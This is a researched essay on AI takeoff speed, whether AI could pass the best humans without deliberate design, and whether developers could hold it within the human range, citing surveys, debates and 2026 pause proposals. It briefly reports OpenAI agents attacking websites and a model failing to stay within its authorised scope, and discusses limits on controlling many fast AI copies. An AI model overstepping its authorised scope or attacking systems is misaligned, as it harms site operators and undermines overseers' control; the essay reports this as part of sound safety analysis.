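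AI might also speed up only some parts of its own development. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that each use half of the total computing power. If AI cuts one process's use to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other process too. They think AI is more likely to accelerate first in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole economy. That would make AI's abilities even more uneven.

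### What experts expected

Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, to which 170 of the 549 people invited replied. Respondents estimated the chance that, once a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. The question covers the upper part of the human range, from the typical person to the best, and some distance above it.

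| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 15% | 90% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% |
| Greek AI researchers | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 5% | 50% |
| All respondents | 10% | 75% |

These figures are medians, and the overall ones overrepresent people already enthusiastic about general AI, because 72 of the replies came from the conferences on that subject. The most-cited researchers thought superintelligence was as likely as not to take more than thirty years after human-level AI. Davidson's one to twelve months and Greenblatt's first year would have surprised nearly all of these groups, but they answered before there were language models like today's.

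Later surveys mostly ask when AI will reach a given level, and the answers have changed quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in one from the year before. That date marks the end of the crossing by the strictest rule, but it doesn't show how long respondents expected the crossing to take.

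Forecasts about automated research bear more directly on the question. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor without human help. In a small METR study from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. If the growth rate tripled from Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, AI would go from the level of the median professional to that of the best in about fourteen months instead of three and a half years.

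## Whether the crossing needs deliberate design

The takeoff models estimate how fast research could improve AI, but not whether anyone has to try to build something smarter than people. People who disagree about whether AI could pass human level by accident often mean different things by "deliberate". It can mean that developers aim for the level an AI reaches, that they understand how its ability works, or that they engineer that ability instead of getting it as a by-product.

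IBM's Deep Blue is a clear case of deliberate design. Its engineers wanted to beat the world chess champion, knew how the program chose its moves, and built it only for chess. Other cases are less clear.

| Case | Did anyone aim for the level? | Did anyone understand the ability? | Did anyone engineer it in particular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's chess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human intelligence | No | No | No |
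| AlphaZero's chess | Yes | Only the learning method | The training, but not the strategies |
| GPT-3's arithmetic | No | No | No |
| Mathematics in reasoning models | Only in wanting improvement | Only the learning method | Yes |

Human intelligence came from evolution, which has no aims. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) argues that if evolution could produce human-level intelligence without forethought, engineers should be able to do it much faster. He acknowledges that evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat. Evolution also hasn't produced anything more intelligent than the best human minds, so it shows that a process without aims can reach the top of the human range, but not that one can go beyond it.

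DeepMind designed AlphaZero's learning method and wanted it to play as well as possible, but the program found its strategies through self-play. Its designers could explain how it learned, but not necessarily why it made a particular move.

GPT-3 is the best example of abilities emerging as a by-product of training. OpenAI trained it to predict text, not specifically to do arithmetic, and its prediction errors fell smoothly as the model grew. But *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that arithmetic, reasoning and translation improved abruptly once models had more than tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

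Reasoning models such as o1 are different because OpenAI trained them to solve problems. But the reward for a correct answer doesn't specify how to find it or how good the model should become. Developers can therefore work on a particular ability without choosing its final level or understanding how it works.

Someone may have to design a good learning method before AI can pass the best humans. But they probably don't have to understand superhuman thinking first, since AlphaZero's designers could not play chess at its level.

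### Methods that keep improving

One argument that the crossing needs no deliberate design is that developers already train neural networks with a general method that gives better results with more computation and data. The method does not depend on any measure of human ability, so training does not have to change when a model reaches human level. If companies keep paying for larger training runs, their models should pass human level the same way they reached it.

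Chalmers made a similar argument before language models existed. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as the average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, so the step between them covers the upper part of the human range. His argument depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems:

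1. If people create AI, they will do it by an extendible method.
2. They will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will produce AI+.

By "soon" he meant within decades, though he thought "within years" would also be reasonable.

Some ways of creating human-level intelligence are not extendible. Biological reproduction is one, because getting better at reproduction doesn't make the children cleverer. Brain emulation, which simulates a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, has the same limit, because a more accurate emulation is just a closer copy of the same person. Researchers could still run the copy faster, modify it, or learn enough from it to find an extendible method. Chalmers expected direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all to be extendible, because researchers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm.

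A language model that only predicts human text is somewhat like a brain emulation, since better predictions bring its output closer to what people would have written. Reinforcement learning can more clearly extend the method beyond human ability, because training can reward answers that no person has found.

The weakest part of the argument is the definition of "extendible", from which Chalmers says the second and third steps follow immediately. But if developers improve an AI of average intelligence, they get one somewhat above average, which may still be far below the best human. They can reach AI+ only if the method stays easy to improve all the way up, and people who think the human range is wide would deny that it does.

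Chalmers considers two other objections. Humans might be at or near a limit of intelligence, or people might be able to create intelligence up to the human level but no higher. He finds neither very plausible. Chess and Go support him for single skills, since programs in both games became far better than the best human players.

His argument also requires people to want to extend the method. He predicts the crossing only "absent defeaters", and his defeaters include disasters, active prevention and disinclination. An unplanned crossing would still depend on companies that pay for larger training runs because they expect more capable models.

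A second version of the argument starts with a specific ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, rather than with intelligence as a whole. Other abilities improve too only if they are correlated with it. Chalmers thought such a correlation more likely for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. If he is right, AI could pass the best humans in some fields its developers hadn't worked on while staying well below them in others.

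### Abilities that people build piece by piece

The economist Robin Hanson expects AI to improve through many separate advances. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he argues that a small system is unlikely to improve itself suddenly and take over the world, because innovation rarely comes in a few large "lumps". AI Impacts' notes on his views give two pieces of evidence. Citation counts for individual papers suggest that progress isn't lumpy in any academic field, and studies of innovation find that most of it consists of many small improvements, with an occasional larger one. Hanson concludes that human-level AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning.

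On this view, people would deliberately build most of the parts that take AI across the human range, even if nobody planned the whole crossing. But citations are only an indirect measure of how much a discovery adds to what AI can do. In the study of training efficiency that Ho described, two changes account for most of the gain, which is quite lumpy. The gain grew with the size of the training run, though, so it would have built up over years. Hanson may therefore be wrong that the important advances are small but still right that people will see the results coming.

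Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI doesn't have to be a single mind pursuing its own goals. He describes AI systems as products of research and development that provide services by performing tasks. Agents, which act on their own to achieve goals, are one of many kinds of product, and progress doesn't depend on them. Together the services could reach a superintelligent level, because one of them would be developing new services. AI could then surpass people at nearly every task without anyone building a general agent.

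Hanson notes that Drexler is writing about lumpy tasks, while his own concern is lumpy innovation. Either can occur without the other, since a single system might do thousands of tasks after decades of small advances, or one discovery might lead to thousands of separate systems.

In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett still agreed with much of Drexler's report but argued that Drexler had neglected foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Barnett had the impression from the report that people would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. A reader of Barnett's post went further and said that AI was moving toward one huge system that acts as a unified entity, and that GPT-4 was already more unified than Drexler's work had led people to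 expect.

The success of foundation models is good evidence that a single training process can produce broad ability, without a separate development effort for each skill. It is weaker evidence against Drexler's claim about agents. GPT-3 could do many kinds of tasks but did not pursue projects of its own, and developers later had to train models specifically to carry out long tasks with tools.

### An algorithm nobody has found

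Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, thinks that investment in language models will never produce superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the human brain has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. Developers get around this with huge amounts of computation and engineering. He expects that someone will eventually discover the core and that AI will then cross the human range very quickly.

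Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm made up of about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building a brain must fit in our fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one kind of brain invented farming, science and rockets. Any of the eight billion people alive can learn industrial design without a research project to adapt their brain to the task. Byrnes expects the same of a future AI, which makes his view almost the opposite of Hanson's.

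Byrnes guesses that such an AI could learn to think at a human level on a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train language models in 2022. He estimates that once the new approach did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, whereas the *AI 2027* scenario assumes millions. He expects this step to take at most about two calendar years. At the low end, a single training run could take AI from apparently irrelevant to superintelligent within a week.

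These figures are so low because Byrnes thinks most of the work comes before anyone outside the project is impressed. Language models reach human level quickly by imitating people, but it is then unclear how to make them much better. Byrnes compares a brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which had no human games to copy and had to learn from scratch. He argues that anything that could stop a brain-like AI from becoming superintelligent would already have stopped it from using language or doing useful intellectual work. He therefore expects a fast crossing even if AI contributes nothing to its own improvement.

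The crossing Byrnes describes would need deliberate design at the start, because researchers would have to find the algorithm. Some are looking for it. After that, nobody would have to design the AI's individual skills, and it could end up far more capable than its creators expected.

Byrnes expects language models themselves to remain ordinary productivity tools, comparable to programming software or a search engine. For example, he says they will never found a company and build it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. One objection is that if a much better approach existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that people seldom miss such a valuable idea for long, but they took many years to put wheels on suitcases.

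The need for a new approach might not delay AI by much. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for guessing how long something will last from how long it has lasted already. If the last breakthrough was *T* years ago, then:

chance of waiting more than *t* further years = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an advance that important within about five years. The rule ignores what researchers are working on, but Alexander thinks it is more likely to overestimate the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. Unlike Byrnes, he expects a new method to begin where language models stop and to improve at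 about the same rate, because companies already have the computing power to scale it up.

### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt made a related objection in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. Before researchers have the complete algorithm, they will have a weaker, less efficient version, which they might combine with language models. Someone with a large data centre could get useful results from it well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He expects this gap to last more than a year and the early system to automate large parts of AI research.

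He also doubts that a simple idea leads quickly to a powerful system. He says the core of today's language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet getting from that core to current models took years of research. A brain-like AI might at first need a thousand times as much computation as a brain to match top human experts, and closing that gap would take time.

Greenblatt thinks AlphaZero also needed more effort than the comparison suggests. He estimates from AlphaGo Zero's progress that it takes 30 to 300 times as much computation to get from the level of a skilled player, two SDs above the median, to three SDs above the best human. That is a gain of about 5.5 SDs. He guesses that AI in general gains 1.2 SDs for each tenfold increase in computation, and at that rate the same gain would take almost 40,000 times as much.

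Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagreed about imitation. Greenblatt argued that developers could add human data to almost any learning method, which would make early versions useful sooner and the crossing more gradual. Byrnes replied that imitation can hinder learning. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. A device in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would probably make it harder for her to learn. Greenblatt answered that language models learn more than repetition, because training on random computer code makes them better at many other things.

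Byrnes then compared language models to the Go programs that preceded AlphaGo, and the new approach to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that on this analogy, language models would automate a large share of human work before the new approach arrived. On the same analogy, the new approach would then need a year or two and vast computing power to beat the best people, so a small team in a basement could not do it.

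Another participant in the discussion argued that evolution works in small steps, so the brain must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. On this view, engineers should get some of the benefits from a partial copy. The reply was that engineers may not copy the parts in the order in which they evolved. A modern steam engine developed gradually from cruder ones, but someone who takes it apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

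Byrnes's forecast also implies a smaller jump as language models improve. He predicts that little research separates superintelligence from the first brain-like AI that can do impressive things language models can't. The better language models get, the more capable an AI has to be to meet that description. If language models were already close to the best human researchers, the new approach would account for only the last part of the crossing, even if Byrnes were right.

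In the same discussion, Greenblatt gave probabilities for several versions of these events.

| Event | Greenblatt's estimate in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A small team goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks | About 3% |
| AI suddenly jumps ahead by at least two years of normal progress before it can fully automate AI research | About 10% |
| Such a jump happens at any time before AI is extremely superintelligent | About 20% |
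| Language models basically scale to general AI or fully automated AI research, if general AI arrives before 2035 | About 65% |
| Superintelligence comes basically from scaling up language models | About 30% |

The 3% estimate is for a team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips succeeding before any larger group has built powerful AI, assuming other groups aren't deliberately holding back. Greenblatt said this estimate wasn't very stable and that he would probably raise it slightly out of respect for people who disagree. He was even less sure of the 65%, though he found it hard to imagine going below 30% or above 90%.

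He equates two years of progress with roughly a 400-fold increase in effective compute. If each tenfold increase adds 1 to 1.2 standard deviations, a 400-fold increase adds 2.6 to 3.1. Even the sudden jump to which he gave a 10% chance would therefore cover only a little more than half the distance from the median professional to the best.

Greenblatt counted the huge investment in AI as modest evidence against a sudden leap from obscurity, because people who expected gradual progress had predicted it, while those who expected a sudden leap had made almost no predictions about it. He thought this should roughly halve the odds of a sudden leap, taking someone who was 90% sure of one down to about 82%.

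By his estimates, a crossing can require new ideas without being sudden. He thought superintelligence would probably not come from scaling up language models alone, but he expected takeoff to last from six months to a few years, and possibly a decade.

### What developers can predict before training

Developers can predict fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text. Researchers measure a model's errors as its loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula, known as a scaling law:

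loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^*a* + *B* / *D*^*b*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Researchers estimate *E* and the other constants from smaller models. If developers divide their computation well between parameters and data, the loss above *E* shrinks by a constant factor each time computation grows tenfold. With both exponents at 0.3, for example, that factor is a reduction of about 29%.

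The formula contains nothing about human ability, which fits the argument that AI can cross the human range without deliberate design. But it can't predict when the crossing happens, because it predicts errors on text rather than how AI performs compared with people.

Even these predictions require careful experiments. Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters for each size, they could see no law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. Even then, they warn, small errors grow when researchers extrapolate to larger models.

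Individual abilities are harder to predict. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. On some tasks larger models do worse, and on others performance falls before it rises. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described abilities that seem to appear suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that smaller models do no better than chance on tasks that require these abilities, while models above a certain size do much better. Many people took this as evidence that nobody could predict what a larger model would be able to do.

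Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might be a mirage created by how researchers score the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model has the same independent chance of getting each digit right. If that chance rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a fully correct answer goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. A test that gives credit only for the whole answer would show a sudden jump, even though scoring each digit would show steady progress.

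This is a good explanation for some of the jumps, but they still matter because a customer needs the whole sum to be right. The steady improvement also helps forecasters only if they think to measure accuracy on individual digits in advance.

Later experiments found abrupt changes that don't depend on all-or-nothing scoring. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied language models of five sizes, with ten models at each size that differed only in their random starting point. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, the probability a model gave to the right answer stayed very low for much of training and then jumped. The timing varied between random starts, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten models at each of the two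 largest sizes learned it.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words affect the next prediction. When they copied attention patterns from just after a jump into the model as it was just before the jump, it could already do most of the task. For an artificial task whose correct attention pattern they knew, they built a preference for that pattern into the model, which then learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Researchers who understand an ability well enough can therefore sometimes produce it deliberately instead of waiting for it to appear.

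These tasks were simple and the models were small. GPT-3 is more than 400 times as large as the largest of them. If larger models behave the same way, developers may be able to predict the chance that a model of a given size will have some ability, but not whether the next model will have it.

Other research has made abilities easier to forecast. Abilities seem to depend more closely on a model's loss than on its size, and often appear once the loss falls below some threshold. Lourie and colleagues report that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their architectures differ. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a way to estimate when an ability will appear by giving smaller models extra training on the task, which makes the ability appear earlier, and extrapolating from those models. Another method predicts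 a model's loss on one set of text from its loss on another, at up to about twenty times the original training computation.

Genewein and colleagues' figures imply that training computation grows about 3.75-fold a year, so a twentyfold increase takes a little over two years. AI would probably take longer than that to go from the level of the median professional to that of the best. Forecasting a model's loss also still doesn't predict what the model will be able to do.

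### What could happen by accident

A company could train a larger model, predict its loss correctly, and then discover that the model outperforms every human expert at a skill the company had neither worked on nor thought to test. "By accident" would then mean that nobody foresaw which ability would cross the human range, as well as when. GPT-3's arithmetic appeared in much this way, though at a far lower level.

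It is harder to see how AI could pass the best people in nearly all cognitive work without anyone intending it. That would probably take many training runs and a lot of money, spent by people who want more capable AI and can see it overtaking humans in one field after another. Even if they didn't know when it would pass the best people or which skills would be last, they could hardly claim they had been trying to keep AI within the human range.

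A sudden leap of the kind Byrnes describes would be more of an accident. Researchers looking for a powerful algorithm might start a training run expecting a modest improvement and end up with a superintelligence. Only the size of the improvement would be accidental. Greenblatt's 3% covers only the case of a small team with little computing power, but a large company could also be surprised.

Automated research could make the crossing less deliberate over time. If AI systems choose the experiments and write the code, people may no longer choose which abilities the next model gains or understand how its training works. But they would still have decided to automate the research and keep funding it.

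## Whether AI can be held within the human range on purpose

If companies can take AI past the best people just by improving a general method, AI will stay within the human range only if they decide to stop there. The main reason to stop is that AI near the top of the range could do a lot of safety research while people could still check its work. But stopping there would take better measurements than anyone has, and a company that stopped would need its rivals to stop too.

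### What the extra time would be for

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post that reconstructs the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy, argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. During takeoff, researchers can experiment on powerful systems instead of speculating about them, and governments can respond to dangers people have already seen. Each generation of AI can also help make the next one safe, as long as the step between them isn't too large.

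One reader objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The technology may mostly determine how much AI improves with each tenfold increase in effective compute, but companies still decide how soon to make the next one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their risks then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

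The main objection is that AI's help with safety may not keep pace with its growing abilities. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI to contribute significantly to safety research. He also thinks a burst of discoveries in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and he doubts that this safety research will move fast enough to make it safe to use all the progress AI could bring to pretraining.

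This is a good objection to relying on AI's help while development continues at full speed. It also supports stopping, because safety research can continue while AI's abilities stay where they are. If AI helps safety and capabilities research equally, a stop may be the only way for safety to catch up. But the extra time would be less useful if AI were bad at the most important safety work. Some of that research depends on judging philosophical arguments, and in METR's tests models were still worse at this than people.

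### The precision it would take

Suppose AI is most useful for safety research in a band between three and five SDs above the median professional, with the best person near the top. At Greenblatt's pace of 1.2 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, each worth 1 to 1.2 SDs, the calculation is:

time in the band = 2 ÷ (1.2 × 1) ≈ 1.7 years, or 2 ÷ (1.2 × 1.2) ≈ 1.4 years

AI would therefore pass through the band in about a year and a half. At that pace, a two-week pause would prevent about 0.05 SD of progress. To keep AI in the band for another year and a half, developers would have to halve the pace of progress throughout its time there. If progress in general has sped up by a factor of 1.9, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, AI would pass through the band in nine or ten months.

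A developer also has to know when AI has entered the band. METR's time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. If each doubling is worth 0.7 SDs, as Greenblatt guesses, that is an error of about 0.8 SDs each way. The uncertainty would then be about 1.7 SDs wide, almost as wide as the band.

An AI's uneven skills make the target harder to define. If a developer keeps the average of those skills within the human range, the best ones may be well above it. If the limit applies to the best skill instead, the AI might reach it in mathematics while still being too poor at designing experiments to be much help.

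Smaller steps between models would reduce the risk of skipping the human range. Doubling effective compute raises ability by about a third of a standard deviation, so a developer could train a slightly better model, test it, and then decide whether to continue. At the current pace, each doubling takes about three months.

Staying in the band is a separate problem, because progress can build up during a pause. If developers stopped large training runs but chips, investment and algorithms kept improving at the usual rate, about two SDs of progress would build up in 17 to 20 months. The first model trained afterwards could jump across the whole band. Researchers call this stored-up capacity a compute overhang. But a pause would probably also slow research on algorithms. One reader of the forum post guessed that algorithms account for about half of progress, and that a six-month pause now would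 therefore shorten the time available later by only three months.

### Copies and speed

A limit on how clever each AI is would not limit how much AI can do. In the Redwood Research essay on effective compute, Greenblatt guesses that when AI fully automates AI research, a company could run about 20,000 copies at once. Each would be roughly as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and would work 50 times as fast:

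20,000 × 50 = 1,000,000 researchers

He gets the speed by multiplying four advantages. AI works around the clock, which makes it 3 times as productive as someone with a normal working week, and it thinks about 5 times as fast. Better coordination doubles its output, and so does varying how much computation it uses or handing work to a cheaper, faster model. The product is 60, which he rounds down to 50.

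None of these copies is better than the best human at AI research, but each does about a year's work in a week. Their number could also keep growing under a cap on quality. Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute allows three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed, and also makes each copy more capable. After six such increases, the company would have about 20 million copies working at 200 times human speed, equivalent to four billion workers. If the company instead held quality fixed and put all the progress into copies and speed, the total would presumably be higher.

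Even if a shortage of chips limited their experiments, a million AI researchers could do a lot of theoretical work. If a fifth of them worked on safety, they would complete about 33,000 researcher-years in two months. That volume of work is the best reason to want AI at this level, but it would also be hard for people to check. If one person could check the output of ten researchers, keeping up with the safety research alone would take 20,000 people.

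A developer who wanted people to stay in charge would therefore have to limit the number and speed of the copies as well as their quality. Greenblatt thinks people might "just barely" control AI four SDs above the human range if they substantially limited its speed and scale, checked much of its work, and made it wait for their decisions. On this view, strict limits on number and speed could make up for some extra quality, so the top of the human range is not necessarily the right place to stop.

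### When only one developer stops

A company can keep its own AI within the human range, but its competitors can still go beyond it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to slow down.

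Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another difficulty. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind the best models. If the leading company stopped and open-weight developers kept their pace, the public would have models at the leader's level about four months later, and nobody could withdraw them. Some followers might slow down without a leader to learn from, since developers can train a model on the outputs of a better one. Amodei wants stronger measures against unauthorised copying of this kind, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

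Even a worldwide limit on training computation would not hold AI at one level, because algorithms would keep improving. If they become three times as efficient each year, effective compute still grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and AI crosses the two-SD band in about four years. If they become ten times as efficient each year, as Ho guesses, the crossing takes less than two years. A METR employee quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* said that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

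### Pauses and pacing in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and in September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* links the suspension to attacks by OpenAI's agents on several websites, including Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In the following months, it announced more powerful models.

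Anthropic suspended some of its higher-risk training for several weeks over the summer. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, though he said explicitly that this did not mean halting training. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with China.

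Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis all supported the proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk qualified his support. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That might prevent some misuse, but AI would still cross the human range inside the companies, and outsiders would know less about it.

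On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. The company also paused new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month.

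Amodei also proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). After training a frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, during which it can use a new model for safety research but not to build a more capable successor.

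The table converts these periods into SDs, assuming AI improves by 1.2 to 1.44 SDs a year, the pace at which it would cross the band in a year and a half.

| Period | Length | Progress in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait | 14 days | 0.05 SD |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | At least 6 weeks | 0.14 to 0.17 SD |
| Wait that Amodei proposes for law | 60 to 90 days | 0.2 to 0.36 SD |
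| Lag of open-weight models | About 4 months | 0.4 to 0.5 SD |
| Usual limit of the US lead over China | 6 to 12 months | 0.6 to 1.4 SD |
| Extra time Amodei hopes to gain | 1 to 2 years | 1.2 to 2.9 SD |

The figures for the two waits are too high if we treat the waits as pauses, because companies can keep using older models for research during them. But a wait applies again to each new generation, so it matters more as AI takes over the research. If every model needed its predecessor's help, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however fast AI worked, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. Four steps as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would add up to almost five SDs, about the distance from the median professional to the best. The legal wait could therefore prevent AI from crossing the human range in weeks, but it would not keep AI within that range for long.

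Critics disagree about whether the plan goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that it would let established companies write the rules and leave nobody checking the regulators. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the safety practices Anthropic wants others to copy are still badly inadequate. He also says the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Without that access, outsiders would find it hard to verify any limit. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still oppose an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it.

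### Limits on how capable AI becomes

The pauses in 2026 were meant to improve safety and security, not to keep AI at a particular level of ability, and the companies expected to continue afterwards. Amodei's legislative plan includes safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further, but a company that met them could make its AI as capable as it liked.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI came closer to proposing a cap. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they think even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. Altman would relax the limits as safety measures and human abilities improve. But he asks how much smarter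 than people AI should become, so the limit he has in mind is above the human range.

Pachocki had suggested a way to measure such limits eight days earlier. He wants developers to agree on a level of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and not to go below it until they can monitor AI better. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which is the same as the model's loss:

log-perplexity = −(average of ln *p*)

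Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's value of about 0.99 means *p* was typically around 37%. GPT-4's value was about 0.91 (40%). A later model began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76 (47%). Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be.

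The distance from 0.76 to that window is 0.06 to 0.08, about the same as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A useful limit would therefore have to be accurate to a few hundredths. Pachocki warns that equal improvements may bring larger gains in ability as models approach the lowest possible perplexity, and nobody knows what that lowest value is. Companies would also need a way to compare their models, because they use different test data and OpenAI's figures come from its internal code.

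A limit on perplexity improves on a limit on computation because it accounts for better pretraining algorithms. However, Pachocki acknowledges that it misses the gains models make by reasoning through a problem before answering. For example, it might not have prevented the improvement from o1 to o3, which came mostly from reinforcement learning. Perplexity also doesn't measure human ability, so someone would still have to work out which value corresponds to the best people, and in which skills. As of 24 November, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reported no other developer agreeing to the proposal.

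US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes their bill, which would outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control", which is a different standard from AI that is better than the best human. A million copies of an AI that matched a first-rate researcher might be too powerful to control, even though no single copy was superintelligent. A program that far surpassed every mathematician might be easy to control if it could do nothing else.
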